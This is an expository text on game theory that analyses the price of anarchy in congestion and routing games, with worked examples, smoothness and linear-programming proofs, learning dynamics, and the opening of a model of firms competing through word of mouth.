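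However, a small change to the game makes the bad equilibrium stable. If each side road costs 0.9 instead of 1, both players pay 1.9 at the bad equilibrium and would pay 2 by switching, so they strictly prefer to stay. Hill and colleagues measure this preference by the stability margin, S, which is the total extra cost that the players would face by switching to their optimal choices, each alone, as a fraction of the total equilibrium cost. For two players without tolls, the chain of inequalities gives

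(1 + S) × equilibrium cost ≤ k × optimal cost,

so the price of anarchy is at most k/(1 + S). Making the side roads cheaper gives games that reach this limit for every possible margin.

| Cost of each side road | Price of anarchy | Stability margin | Players switch if the chance that the other does exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 20% |
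| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

When the ratio is 1.9, the players remain at the bad equilibrium only if each is at least 95% sure that the other will stay. This is plausible if they have used the same routes for years, but not if they are choosing for the first time. Equilibria with somewhat lower ratios could therefore last, but at a ratio of exactly 2 the slightest doubt would lead a player to switch.

### Players with the same routes to choose from

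A game is symmetric if all players have the same options, for example if they travel between the same two places. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that for N players and costs of the form ax + b, the price of anarchy over pure equilibria of symmetric games is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is 8/5 for two players. Their worst-case example was not a road network, and nobody knew whether a network could reach this ratio until Correa, de Jong and colleagues (2019) showed more than a decade later, in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, that it can.

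Two players travel through a network of two roads from the start to the finish, each with three stretches. The first and last stretches cost each player 2x and the middle one costs x, where x is the number of players using that stretch. A free link leads from the end of each middle stretch to the beginning of the other road's middle stretch. If the players take separate roads, each has a cost of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Each could instead drive the first two stretches of one road, cross over, and drive the last two stretches of the other. If both do this, starting on different roads, they share both middle stretches and each has a cost of 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8.

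This is an equilibrium because neither player can get below a cost of 8 by switching routes. Staying on one road throughout would cost 2 for the first stretch, 2 for the middle one and 4 for the last, where the other player is, for a total of 8. Taking the other road from the start would cost 4 + 2 + 2, also 8. The players' combined cost is 16 at this equilibrium and 10 at the optimum, so the ratio is 16/10 = 8/5.

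The ratio cannot be higher because each player could switch to either of the two optimal routes, not just to their own. Suppose that all resources cost x, and let y and z be the numbers of players who use a resource in the optimum and at the equilibrium. The total cost is then the sum of y² over the resources in the optimum, and the sum of z² at the equilibrium. Since neither player gains by switching to either optimal route, twice a player's equilibrium cost is at most the sum of what they would pay on the two routes. Adding this up for both players gives

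2 × equilibrium cost ≤ the sum of y(2 + z) over all resources.

Both y and z are 0, 1 or 2, and for all nine combinations

y(2 + z) ≤ (8/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Twice the equilibrium cost is therefore at most 8/3 of the optimal cost plus 1/3 of the equilibrium cost, so the equilibrium cost is at most 8/5 of the optimal cost. The inequality is an equality when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2, and these are the only combinations that occur in Correa and colleagues' network. Multiplying a resource's cost by a positive number scales both sides equally, and adding a non-negative constant to the cost can only increase the slack.

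### Players with different amounts of traffic

Players often differ in size. A haulage company may send many lorries along a road where a small firm sends one. Suppose the heavy player has w units of traffic, the light player has 1, and a resource with total traffic x costs ax + b. Such games still have pure equilibria, but games with other increasing cost functions may not.

The light player's traffic can raise the delay on the heavy player's optimal route by a factor of at most 1 + 1/w, while the heavy player's traffic can raise the delay on the light player's optimal route by a factor of 1 + w. If w is 3, these factors are 4/3 and 4. The price of anarchy depends on how much the total delay can rise.

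*Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* answers this with a network of five junctions, a to e. Both players start at a. The heavy player wants to reach d and the light player wants to reach e, and both can go through either b or c. When the heavy player's weight w is 3, the delay on a road carrying total weight x is 4x from a to b, 3x from a to c, and 13x from c to e. The other roads have no delay. The players' delays, with the heavy player's first, are as follows.

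| | Light: via b | Light: via c |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy: via b** | 16, 16 | 12, 16 |
| **Heavy: via c** | 9, 4 | 12, 25 |

The optimal total delay is 13, with the heavy player going through c and the light player through b. If they swap, the heavy player's delay is 12 and the light player's is 3 + 13 = 16. Neither gains by changing alone, because their delays would stay the same. The ratio is 28/13, or about 2.154. Both players are as badly off as they can be, with delays of 4/3 and 4 times their optimal delays, respectively.

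The ratio stays far below 4 because the heavy player also pays for the congestion they cause. Let H and L be the heavy and light players' costs in the optimum. At an equilibrium, the heavy player's cost is at most (1 + 1/w)H, and the light player's is at most (1 + w)L. But the light player also pays at most

L + the heavy player's equilibrium cost,

because the extra delay on the light player's optimal route comes from the heavy player's traffic, and the heavy player experiences that delay too.

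If L is small compared with H, the limit of (1 + w)L keeps the light player's cost low. If L is large, the second limit does so. The worst case is where the two limits are equal, which happens when L/H = (w + 1)/w². For w = 3 this is 4/9, exactly the proportion in the network. Adding the two players' costs at this point gives a price of anarchy of

2 + (w − 1)/(w² + w + 1).

The price of anarchy is 2 for players of equal size, rises to 1 + 2/√3 (about 2.155) at w = 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73, and then falls back towards 2. A difference in size therefore raises it by at most 8%. The three limits also hold on average when the players randomise, so the result covers mixed equilibria.

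The total above counts both players' delays equally. If we weight each delay by the player's traffic instead, the equilibria remain the same, but the totals in the example become 3 × 12 + 16 = 52 and 3 × 9 + 4 = 31, for a ratio of 1.68. With this weighting, the price of anarchy is 1 + w(2w + 1)/(w³ + w + 1). It is highest at w ≈ 1.27, where it is about 2.041, and falls towards 1 as w grows, because the total then consists almost entirely of the heavy player's delay, which the light player hardly affects.

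In symmetric games, the difference in size matters more. Suppose again that the narrow road has delay x, and let the wide road always have delay w + 1. If both players take the narrow road, each has a delay of w + 1, and neither gains by moving. If the heavy player moved to the wide road, the light player's delay would fall from w + 1 to 1, and the total would fall from 2w + 2 to w + 2. The ratio is 4/3 for equal players, 1.83 for w = 10, and approaches 2 as w grows. It never exceeds 2 in symmetric games with delays of the form ax + b.

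The following table gives the highest ratios for two players and costs of the form ax + b. Where the players move in turn, the ratio is for the worst order of play.

| Players' options and traffic | Simultaneous choice | Moving in turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Any options, equal traffic** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Any options, unequal traffic** | 2.155 | 2 |
| **Any options, unequal traffic, weighted delays** | 2.041 | 1.5 |
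| **Same options, equal traffic** | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| **Same options, unequal traffic** | 2 | between 1.4 and 2 |
| **Same options, unequal traffic, weighted delays** | 1.610 | between 1.4 and 1.5 |

*Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* uses a linear program to find the figures for unequal traffic.

### Why moving in turn helps two players

The bad equilibrium has a ratio of 2 here, but as with the two computing jobs, it disappears if A moves first. A takes road 1, B's best reply is road 2, and each player has a cost of 1.

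Moving in turn does not remove all the loss, because the first player can take a resource that the other needs more. de Jong and Uetz (2019), in *The sequential price of anarchy for affine congestion games with few players*, give an example with three resources that cost each user x, x and 2x, where x is the number of players using the resource. A moves first and can use resource 1 or 2, and B can use resource 2 or 3. The optimum puts A on resource 1 and B on resource 2, for a total cost of 2. But A's cost is also 1 on resource 2 if B uses resource 3. Once A has taken resource 2, B's cost is 2 on either resource, so B may choose resource 3. The total is then 3, and the ratio is 1.5. This outcome relies on both players being indifferent, but lowering the cost of resource 2 slightly and that of resource 3 by three times as much makes it the only subgame-perfect outcome, with a ratio still almost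 1.5.

De Jong and Uetz also proved that the ratio cannot exceed 1.5 for costs of the form ax + b. Let P and Q be A's and B's costs in the optimum. Suppose A makes their optimal choice and B replies with the best route for B, which may overlap with A's. Let s be the extra cost that the overlap causes each of them.

A could have made this choice, so A's actual cost is at most P + s. B's reply would cost B at most Q, because B could have chosen their part of the optimum instead. The overlap accounts for s of this cost, so the same route would cost B at most Q − s if A used none of it.

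In the actual outcome, B can still use that route. Meeting A on it at most doubles its cost, so B pays at most 2(Q − s). Meeting A also adds no more than what A pays, so B pays at most (Q − s) + (P + s) = P + Q. If we count A's cost twice and add both limits on B's cost,

2 × total cost ≤ 2(P + s) + 2(Q − s) + (P + Q) = 3(P + Q).

The extra cost s cancels out. If B's reply to the optimal choice would hurt A, that reply must be a route that is low-cost for B on its own, and B can also use this route after A's actual choice.

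If the players differ in size, the total cost can be higher when the larger player moves first. Suppose A has 3 units of traffic and B has 1. Resource 1 costs A 3, resource 2 costs each user its total load x, and resource 3 costs B 4. A's cost is 3 on either resource 1 or resource 2. If A takes resource 2, B's cost would be 4 there, so B may take resource 3 for the same cost. The total is then 7, whereas the optimum is 3 + 1 = 4, with A on resource 1 and B on resource 2. The ratio is 1.75, and it approaches 2 as A's traffic grows.

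| Heavy player's traffic ÷ light player's | Simultaneous | In turn | Simultaneous, weighted delays | In turn, weighted delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 1.91 | 1.21 | 1.10 |

Moving in turn lowers the highest ratio for every combination of sizes, but the advantage shrinks as the players become more unequal.

### Blocking the other player's routes

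In symmetric networks with players of equal size, Correa and colleagues found that the highest ratio for two players who move in turn is 7/5. In their example, both players start at a town and can either take a direct road to the destination, with cost 4x, or go through a junction. Two roads lead to the junction, with costs x and 2x, and two branches lead from it to the destination, each with cost x. A free link lets a player drive the costly parts of both branches in one trip.

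In the optimum, both players go through the junction on separate roads and separate branches, with costs of 2 and 3. But in one subgame-perfect outcome, A moves first and drives the costly parts of both branches, for a total cost of 3. Going through the junction would then cost B 4, with 2 to reach it and 2 for either branch, so B does no worse by taking the direct road, which also costs 4. The players' total cost is then 7 instead of 5.

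A drives further than necessary, which keeps B off the road to the junction. If A used only one branch, B could share that road and use the other branch, and A's cost would still be 3. Once B has taken the direct road, A would prefer to use only one branch, for a cost of 2, so this outcome is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

The same idea makes some games very hard to solve. Correa and colleagues built networks in which A wants to block many branches, one for each town on a map, and the best way to do so is a route that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which no known method solves quickly on all maps. Finding the subgame-perfect outcome is therefore at least as hard, even with two players in a symmetric network, but a pure equilibrium of the simultaneous game is easy to compute in these networks. The lower ratios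 for moving in turn depend on the first player being able to do this calculation, which is realistic for a few routes but not for a large network.

### Three or more players

With three players, someone who switches can meet two rivals on the same resource. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use this in an example with six resources, h₁ to h₃ and g₁ to g₃, each of which costs each user x when x players use it. Player 1 can use either h₁ and g₁, or g₂, h₂ and h₃. The options for players 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, with player 3 using g₁ in the longer option. If everyone chooses their two-resource option, each player's cost is 2. If everyone chooses the longer one, each h has two users and each g has one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who switched back would share their h with two rivals and their g with one, for a cost of 3 + 2 = 5, so no one gains by switching and the ratio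 is 5/2.

The example has a ratio of 5/2, which is the upper limit for any number of players. At its equilibrium, half the resources have two users and half have one, so the average total cost per resource is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If each player considered switching alone to their optimal choice, the costs would also average (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 per resource, so the players are just willing to stay. If every resource had two users at the equilibrium and one in the optimum, the total cost would be 4 per resource and switching would cost at most 3, so at least one player would switch. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved the limit for pure equilibria, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005) proved it independently in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*.

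Awerbuch and colleagues found that when players have unequal traffic and their delays are weighted by it, the limit on the price of anarchy is about 2.618 for any number of players, compared with 2.041 for two. The gap widens for costs that rise faster. According to *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018), Aland and colleagues showed that the exact limit for polynomial costs of degree d is Φ^(d+1), where Φ is the positive solution of (Φ + 1)^d = Φ^(d+1).

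| Degree of the cost function | Two players, equal traffic | Any number of players, unequal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.91 |
| 3 | 8 | 47.8 |

Most of this gap comes from the number of players rather than their sizes. Even when all players have equal traffic, the limit for many players grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power d.

The bound on the longest delay also weakens as players are added. With two players and delays of the form ax + b, the longest delay at equilibrium is at most twice the optimum. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give a network in which this ratio grows with the square root of the number of players. In a small version, one player crosses three segments in a row, and two local players cross each segment. Each segment has one fast road, with delay x when x players use it, and two slow roads with delay 3x. In the optimum, the long-distance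 player takes the fast roads, each local player takes a separate slow road, and everyone's delay is 3. In the bad equilibrium, everyone takes the fast roads. Each local player's delay is still 3, but the long-distance player's is 9. Nobody gains by switching, because an empty slow road would also give a delay of 3. With k segments, each with k − 1 local players and k − 1 slow roads of delay kx, the ratio is k.

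Roughgarden and Tardos showed, however, that the price of anarchy for linear costs is at most 4/3, even with many players, if each has only a tiny share of the traffic. A tiny player who switches roads barely increases the delay on the new road, so they have no reason to stay on a much worse route.

### Why moving in turn can fail with many players

For two players, moving in turn lowers the highest ratio from 2 to 1.5. De Jong and Uetz found that it also lowers the ratio for three players. The ratio does not stay below 5/2 for every number of players, though they had conjectured that it would.

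| Number of players | Simultaneous choice | Moving in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.65 |
| n, for large n | 2.5 | at least proportional to √n, and at most n |

Correa and colleagues proved the result for large n with a symmetric network in which later players punish anyone who takes a sensible route. The network has m segments in a row, each with many parallel links that cost 1/m per user. Players need only one link in each segment, but zero-cost connections let them use several. In the optimum, nearly every player has one link to themselves in each segment and a total cost of 1.

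In the bad outcome, nearly every player uses √m links in each segment, and √m players share each link. Each player's cost is √m × √m/m = 1 per segment, or m in total. If a player uses fewer links, later players join those links until, in every segment, m players share one of them. The player's cost is then still at least 1 per segment, so the player gains nothing by taking the shorter route.

A threat works only if carrying it out is in the later players' interest. Each of them therefore joins the deviating player in just one segment and takes empty links in the others, for a total cost slightly less than 2. A player who refused to take part would have a cost of at least 2, because later players choosing between equally crowded links would pick that player's links first. With two players, nobody moves after B to reward B for punishing A or penalise B for failing to do so. B therefore takes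 the lowest-cost route, and the proof of the 1.5 limit relies on this.

This failure depends on how players choose between equally good options. The same network also has an optimal subgame-perfect outcome, and Correa and colleagues left open whether the ratio can still grow without limit in symmetric games where no player ever faces a tie.

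## Smoothness and linear programming as general proof methods

Most bounds for two players sharing resources come from comparing each player's cost at equilibrium with the cost they would face if they alone switched to their part of the optimum. Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) turned this comparison into a general method whose bounds hold for players who randomise or learn as well as for pure equilibria. Linear programming, which maximises a quantity under constraints, can find the best bound for a class of two-player games, along with a game that reaches it.

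### The smoothness inequality

Let s be an equilibrium, s* an optimum, C the total cost of an outcome and Cᵢ the cost to player i. Roughgarden describes the method in three steps. The first is to choose the optimum s*. The second is to apply the equilibrium condition once for each player, which states that player i's cost at s is no higher than it would be if they alone switched to their choice in s*. The third is to add up these inequalities and compare the result with C(s*) and C(s), using only facts about the game's costs.

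The third step works if the game is smooth. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ less than 1, if for every outcome s

sum of Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s),

where (s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is the outcome after player i has switched to their optimal choice and everyone else has stayed. If s is an equilibrium, C(s) is at most the sum on the left, so

C(s) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s).

Subtracting μ × C(s) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ shows that the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

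The two-player congestion proof is a smoothness argument with μ = 0. Let k be the largest value of c(2)/c(1). If a player switches to their strategy in the optimal outcome, their cost is at most k times what it is in that outcome, whatever the other player does. Adding up both players' costs gives λ = k, so the price of anarchy is at most k.

With more players, the cost of switching depends on how crowded the resources are at s, and the term with μ accounts for this. Suppose that each resource costs ax + b when x players use it, with a and b not negative. Let y players use a resource in the optimum and z players use it at s. Each of the y players would pay at most a(z + 1) + b for it after switching alone. The proof therefore needs a bound on y(z + 1), and for all whole numbers

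y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

For y = 1, this rearranges to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which is true because no whole number lies strictly between 1 and 2. For y = 0, it is obvious. For y ≥ 2, the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, multiplied by 3, is (z − 3y/2)² + 11y²/4 − 3y, which is positive. The constant b adds b·y to the cost of switching and at least (5/3)b·y to the right-hand side. Summing over all resources gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2 for any number of players.

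For a resource that somebody uses, the two sides are equal only if y = 1 and z is 1 or 2. Every resource in Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's three-player example meets this condition, so the example reaches 5/2.

The same calculation shows that the smoothness inequality can fail when b is negative. For one resource with y = z = 1, the inequality is 2a + b ≤ 2(a + b), which holds only if b ≥ 0.

According to the lecture notes *Approximation in Algorithmic Game Theory*, it matters that the social cost is the sum of the players' costs. Otherwise, adding up the players' inequalities does not give the quantity we want to bound. The 5/2 bound therefore does not apply when the social cost is the longest delay.

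When players maximize payoffs instead of minimizing costs, the inequality is reversed. Let W(s) be the welfare of an outcome s, and suppose that the players' payoffs never add up to more than W(s). Suppose also that the payoffs they would each get by switching alone from s to their strategy in the optimal outcome s* always total at least λ × W(s*) − μ × W(s). Then W(s) is at least this amount at an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ. Many proofs about competing firms and bidders take this form.

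### Players who randomise or learn

A bound for pure equilibria is of limited use if the players never reach a pure equilibrium. One may not exist, or it may be hard to compute or learn. The bound also does not always carry over to other kinds of equilibrium. For two players on two identical links, every pure equilibrium is optimal, but the price of anarchy is 3/2 if we include the mixed equilibrium.

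Smoothness bounds do carry over, because the proof only compares each player's cost with that of one fixed action, s*ᵢ. If s comes from a coarse correlated equilibrium, then

E[C(s)] ≤ sum of E[Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × E[C(s)].

The first inequality is the equilibrium condition, and the second is the smoothness inequality averaged over outcomes. The bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before, and it covers mixed equilibria as a special case.

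It also covers players who learn, even if their play never settles down. If player i's average regret over n rounds is rᵢ, the same argument gives

average total cost ≤ (λ × C(s*) + sum of the rᵢ)/(1 − μ).

In the two-player game with two main roads and two side roads, the optimum has total cost 2 and the worst equilibrium has total cost 4. A player's cost is always between 1 and 3, so exponential weights keeps each player's average regret below 0.034 after 10,000 rounds. With smoothness parameters λ = 2 and μ = 0, the average total cost is then below 4.07, regardless of how the players started.

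The method also covers players who ignore small savings. If players change route only when the saving exceeds a tenth of the new route's cost, each player's cost is at most 1.1 times what it would be on any other route. We can then replace λ and μ by 1.1λ and 1.1μ, which raises the limit from 2.5 to about 2.89 for costs of the form ax + b.

Roughgarden extended the method to games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Suppose each driver knows their own destination but only the probabilities of the others'. A driver cannot work out their part of the optimum, because it depends on where everyone else is going. They can instead draw random destinations for the others, with the right probabilities, and take the route that would be optimal for them if those destinations were real. Now y counts drivers with imagined destinations and z counts actual drivers, but the inequality for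 y(z + 1) still applies because it holds for any two whole numbers. The expected total cost at equilibrium is therefore still at most 5/2 times the expected optimum. This argument requires the destinations to be independent, and no general result of this kind holds when they are correlated.

### When the bound is too high

For any set of allowed cost functions, the best smoothness bound for congestion games equals the highest price of anarchy that pure equilibria can reach in those games. For a single game, however, the bound can exceed the actual price of anarchy.

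For example, two players, A and B, each choose one of two identical links. A player waits 1 when alone on a link and 2 when sharing it. One optimum puts A on link 1 and B on link 2.

| Outcome s | Total delay | Sum of the players' delays after each switches alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A on link 1, B on link 2** | 2 | 2 |
| **A on link 2, B on link 1** | 2 | 4 |
| **Both on the same link** | 4 | 3 |

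Smoothness requires 2λ + 2μ to be at least 4 and 2λ + 4μ to be at least 3. The lowest value of λ/(1 − μ) under these conditions is 5/3, at λ = 5/2 and μ = −1/2. But in every coarse correlated equilibrium of this game, the expected total delay is at most 3/2 times the optimum. A player who tosses a fair coin has an expected delay of 1.5 whatever the other player does, so neither player's expected delay at equilibrium exceeds 1.5.

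The smoothness proof gives a weaker bound here because it compares A's delay only with always using link 1, and B's only with always using link 2. If the players share a link two thirds of the time, equally often on each link, and use each other's optimal links the rest of the time, each waits 5/3 on average. A would also wait 5/3 by always using link 1, so the proof doesn't rule this case out, even though A would wait only 4/3 by always using link 2. If the proof instead compares each player's delay with tossing the coin, the delays after switching total 3, which gives the exact bound of 3/2 times the optimum. The strength of the bound therefore depends on which switches the proof considers.

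### Letting a linear program find the worst game

For two players, we can also search for the worst game directly. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* does this with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them.

A game can have any number of resources and strategies, but the search only needs to consider four actions: A's optimal choice, A's equilibrium choice, and the same two for B. Deleting every other action preserves the optimum and the equilibrium, so the ratio doesn't change. Two resources that belong to exactly the same actions can be merged by adding their costs. There are 16 possible combinations of the four actions, and a resource that belongs to none of them can be ignored, so 15 resources are enough.

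Each remaining resource costs ax + b, and its two coefficients are the unknowns. The program then maximises the total cost at the equilibrium under these constraints:

- the optimum has a total cost of 1, and no other combination of the four actions costs less;
- A pays no more at the equilibrium than after switching alone to A's optimal choice;
- B pays no more at the equilibrium than after switching alone to B's optimal choice;
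- no coefficient is negative.

The optimal cost can be fixed at 1 without loss of generality because rescaling all costs does not change the ratio. Every feasible solution of the program describes a game, and every game with a positive optimal cost gives a feasible solution after rescaling, so the maximum is exactly the price of anarchy for the class.

If the players have equal traffic, the maximum is 2. One solution uses only four resources.

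| Resource | Actions that contain it | Cost with x users |
|---|---|---|
| **Road 1** | A's optimal choice, B's equilibrium choice | x/2 |
| **Road 2** | B's optimal choice, A's equilibrium choice | x/2 |
| **A's side road** | A's equilibrium choice | x/2 |
| **B's side road** | B's equilibrium choice | x/2 |

This is the earlier game with two main roads and two side roads, with every cost halved, so the optimum costs 1 and the equilibrium costs 2.

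### Reading a proof off the dual

The solution shows that the ratio can be 2. To prove that it can't be higher, we use a second linear program, the dual. We can derive any upper bound on the equilibrium cost that follows from the constraints by multiplying each constraint by some number, which cannot be negative for an inequality, and adding the results. Solving the dual gives the multipliers that produce the lowest bound. A basic theorem of linear programming guarantees that this bound equals the maximum in the original program.

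Here the best multipliers are 2 for the constraint that fixes the optimal cost and 1 for each player's equilibrium inequality. To turn them into a proof, we add the two inequalities, which shows that the equilibrium cost is at most the sum of the two players' costs of switching. We then check one resource at a time that this sum is at most twice the optimal cost. For a resource with cost ax:

- if neither optimal choice contains it, it adds nothing to the cost of switching;
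- if one optimal choice contains it, it adds a to the optimal cost and at most 2a to the cost of switching;
- if both contain it, it adds 4a to the optimal cost and at most 4a to the cost of switching.

A constant b adds the same amount to both costs, so the equilibrium cost is at most 2. This is the smoothness proof with λ = 2 and μ = 0, derived mechanically from the multipliers.

The check also shows how to build a worst-case game. In such a game, only resources whose comparison has no slack can have a positive cost. These are the resources in no optimal choice (the side roads in the table) and those in one player's optimal choice and the other's equilibrium choice (the main roads). The costs can still vary. For example, if road 1 costs x/3 and road 2 costs 2x/3, A needs no side road, B's side road costs 1, and the ratio is still 2.

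Other limits for two players follow in the same way. In symmetric games, each player can switch to either optimal choice, which gives four equilibrium inequalities. Multiplying each by 3/5 and combining them gives the limit of 8/5. When players move in turn, the program needs a fifth action, B's best reply to A's optimal choice. Adding a reply does not work for symmetric games with turns, because A could also use B's reply, B would need a reply to that, and so on without end.

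If the players have different amounts of traffic, solving the linear program gives the ratio for only one pair of weights at a time. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* found the general formulas by solving the program exactly for several pairs and looking for a pattern. For example, when the lighter player moves first and the objective is the sum of the two delays, weights of 1 and 7 give 16/9 and weights of 1 and 13 give 28/15. Both fit 1 + w/(2 + w), where w is the heavier player's weight. Prime weights made the pattern easier to see because fewer factors cancelled. The multipliers also followed patterns, which were used to prove the formulas. The formulas are already complicated for two players, and a similar analysis for three seems infeasible.

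### One multiplier or several

In *The Limits of Smoothness*, Nadav and Roughgarden used a different linear program, which applies to a single game with known costs. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the outcomes, and it maximises the expected total cost subject to the equilibrium conditions. This works for coarse correlated equilibria because their conditions are linear in the probabilities. It does not work directly for mixed Nash equilibria, in which the players must also randomise independently.

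The dual again gives the proofs, and smoothness turns out to be a special case. We can rearrange the smoothness inequality as

C(s) ≤ p × C(s*) + z × (C(s) − sum of Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)),

with p = λ/(1 − μ) and z = 1/(1 − μ). The number p is the bound, and z is a multiplier for the players' equilibrium inequalities. Smoothness uses the same multiplier for every player, so it only requires that the players would not gain in total by switching to their parts of the optimum. Nadav and Roughgarden call a distribution that meets this weaker condition an average coarse correlated equilibrium, and proved that the best smoothness bound for a game equals the ratio for the worst one.

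The weaker condition can allow outcomes that one player would clearly gain by abandoning. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a job of size 2 and a job of size 1 each choose between two machines. On either machine, the delay equals the total size of the jobs there, except that it is 100 if both jobs use machine 2. The optimum puts them on separate machines for a total delay of 3. Suppose that the large job always uses machine 2, and the small job uses machine 2 just over half the time and machine 1 otherwise. The average total delay is about 102, or 34 times the optimum. Always using machine 1 would reduce the large job's average delay by about 49, but always using machine 2 would increase the small job's by about 49. These changes cancel out, so this is an average coarse correlated equilibrium, and no smoothness bound for the game can be below 34. With a separate multiplier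 for each player, the bound is about 2.

Separate multipliers also give the exact limit for players with unequal traffic. If the heavy player has 3 units and the light player 1, and the objective is the sum of their delays, no single pair of λ and μ that covers all such games gives a bound below 4. Multiplying the heavy player's inequality by 21/13 and the light player's by 1 lowers the bound to the exact limit, 28/13.

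Nadav and Roughgarden note that separate multipliers do not help in symmetric games, so the bound for two identical links stays at 5/3 unless the proof also uses the players' option of switching to their other link.

### Worst cases that learners avoid

Piliouras and colleagues object to these bounds because the worst-case equilibria that make them exact are unstable. In the three-player game with a ratio of 5/2, each player can use two resources or three, and at the bad equilibrium everyone uses three. If the other two players choose their short options with probabilities q and r, the long option costs a player 2q + 2r more than the short one. The short option is therefore cheaper unless both opponents are certain to choose the long one, in which case the two cost the same. Players who start from any mixture of the two options and gradually shift towards the cheaper one move away from the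 bad equilibrium.

The four-player game that Awerbuch and colleagues used for the same limit behaves differently. Its bad equilibrium is a saddle point between the optimum and some even more crowded outcomes. Players who start nearby can move towards it at first and slow down, but they eventually leave and end up at the optimum.

The bad equilibrium becomes stable if we change the costs slightly, but Piliouras and colleagues argue that very few starting points then lead to it. We can check their claim in the two-player game by lowering the cost of the side roads below 1 and averaging over random starting points, as they do.

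| Cost of each side road | Worst-case ratio | Starting points that lead to the bad equilibrium | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.8% | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 11% | 1.06 |
| 0.33 | 1.33 | 26% | 1.09 |

The objection is right that, in these games, the worst-case ratio is a poor predictor of what learners will do from a random start. But the figures in the last column depend on a particular learning rule and on every starting point being equally likely. The upper bound of 2 holds without either assumption, so it is useful to a planner who knows the cost functions but not the drivers' habits. It also applies to drivers who have already settled at the bad equilibrium.

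A second objection, from Piliouras and colleagues, is that players in a coarse correlated equilibrium may use only dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Suppose two players choose between two identical links, each with a delay equal to the number of players on it, and each player can also pay a pointless toll of 0.2. They always use different links, swap every day, and always pay the toll, so each has a cost of 1.2. Always using link 1 without the toll would cost 1.5 on average, because the other player is there half the time, and the same holds for link 2. Neither player therefore has any regret, although each could save 0.2 a day by keeping to the same pattern and not paying.

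This example is a good reason not to treat low regret as proof of sensible play. The stricter condition of correlated equilibrium rules it out, because a player assigned a link with the toll would do better on the same link without it. The smoothness bound concerns only the total cost, which here is 1.2 times the optimum. Its strength is that it holds even for players who make this kind of mistake.

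For the same reason, an outcome is not reasonable just because its cost is within the bound. If four players crowd onto one of two identical links, each waits 4, and the total is 16 instead of the optimal 8. The ratio of 2 is below 5/2, but each player could have guaranteed an expected delay of at most 2.5 by choosing a link with a coin toss. The crowded outcome is not an equilibrium of any kind, and players with low regret would not keep repeating it. Piliouras and colleagues give a general version of this example to show how permissive the bound is.

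The guarantee fails for learners who overreact. Piliouras and colleagues consider a very large number of drivers on two identical roads, where the delay on each road is its share of the drivers raised to the power p. If the drivers respond too strongly to the latest delays, most of them switch to whichever road was emptier the day before, and the crowd moves back and forth forever. As the response gets stronger, the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum. For p = 1 this ratio is 2, whereas the ratio at equilibrium never exceeds 4/3 when delays are linear and each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. The overreacting drivers have high regret, however. A driver who always stayed on the same road would face delays of about 1 and 0 on alternate days, which is half the average delay of the drivers who follow the crowd.

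## Two firms competing for customers in a network

Two firms that promote rival products by word of mouth can help each other as well as compete, because a customer whom one firm wins may make their friends more likely to buy from either firm. In a congestion game, one player's use of a road can only slow the other down. Whether the price of anarchy is bounded in the firms' game depends on whether the rivalry or the help is stronger.

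### A model of word of mouth

Firms often give free samples to a few people and rely on them to persuade others. Goyal and Kearns's *Competitive Contagion in Networks* (2012) models two firms that do this at the same time, and Goyal, Heidari and Kearns (2014) extended the analysis under the same title. The firms, Red and Blue, sell similar products and know who influences whom. Each has a fixed number of seeds to place on people to make them its first customers. If both firms seed the same person, each wins that person with probability proportional to the number of seeds it placed there.

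The products then spread. A schedule determines who gets to decide, and when. People who have adopted a product keep it. Anyone else whose turn comes looks at their neighbours, meaning the people who influence them, and decides in two steps.

- They adopt a product with probability f(x), where x is the fraction of their neighbours who have adopted either one. This switching function f rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1.
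- If they adopt, they choose Red with probability g(y), where y is Red's share of the neighbours who have adopted. This is the selection function. With the linear function g(y) = y, the person in effect copies a randomly chosen neighbour who has adopted.

Suppose that one of a person's four neighbours has Red, one has Blue and two have neither, so x = 1/2. With f(x) = x and linear g, the person adopts Red with probability 1/4 and Blue with probability 1/4. With f(x) = x², each probability falls to 1/8. The function f(x) = xʳ is concave if r is below 1, so the first few neighbours to adopt matter most. It is convex if r is above 1, so people tend to wait until most of their neighbours have adopted.

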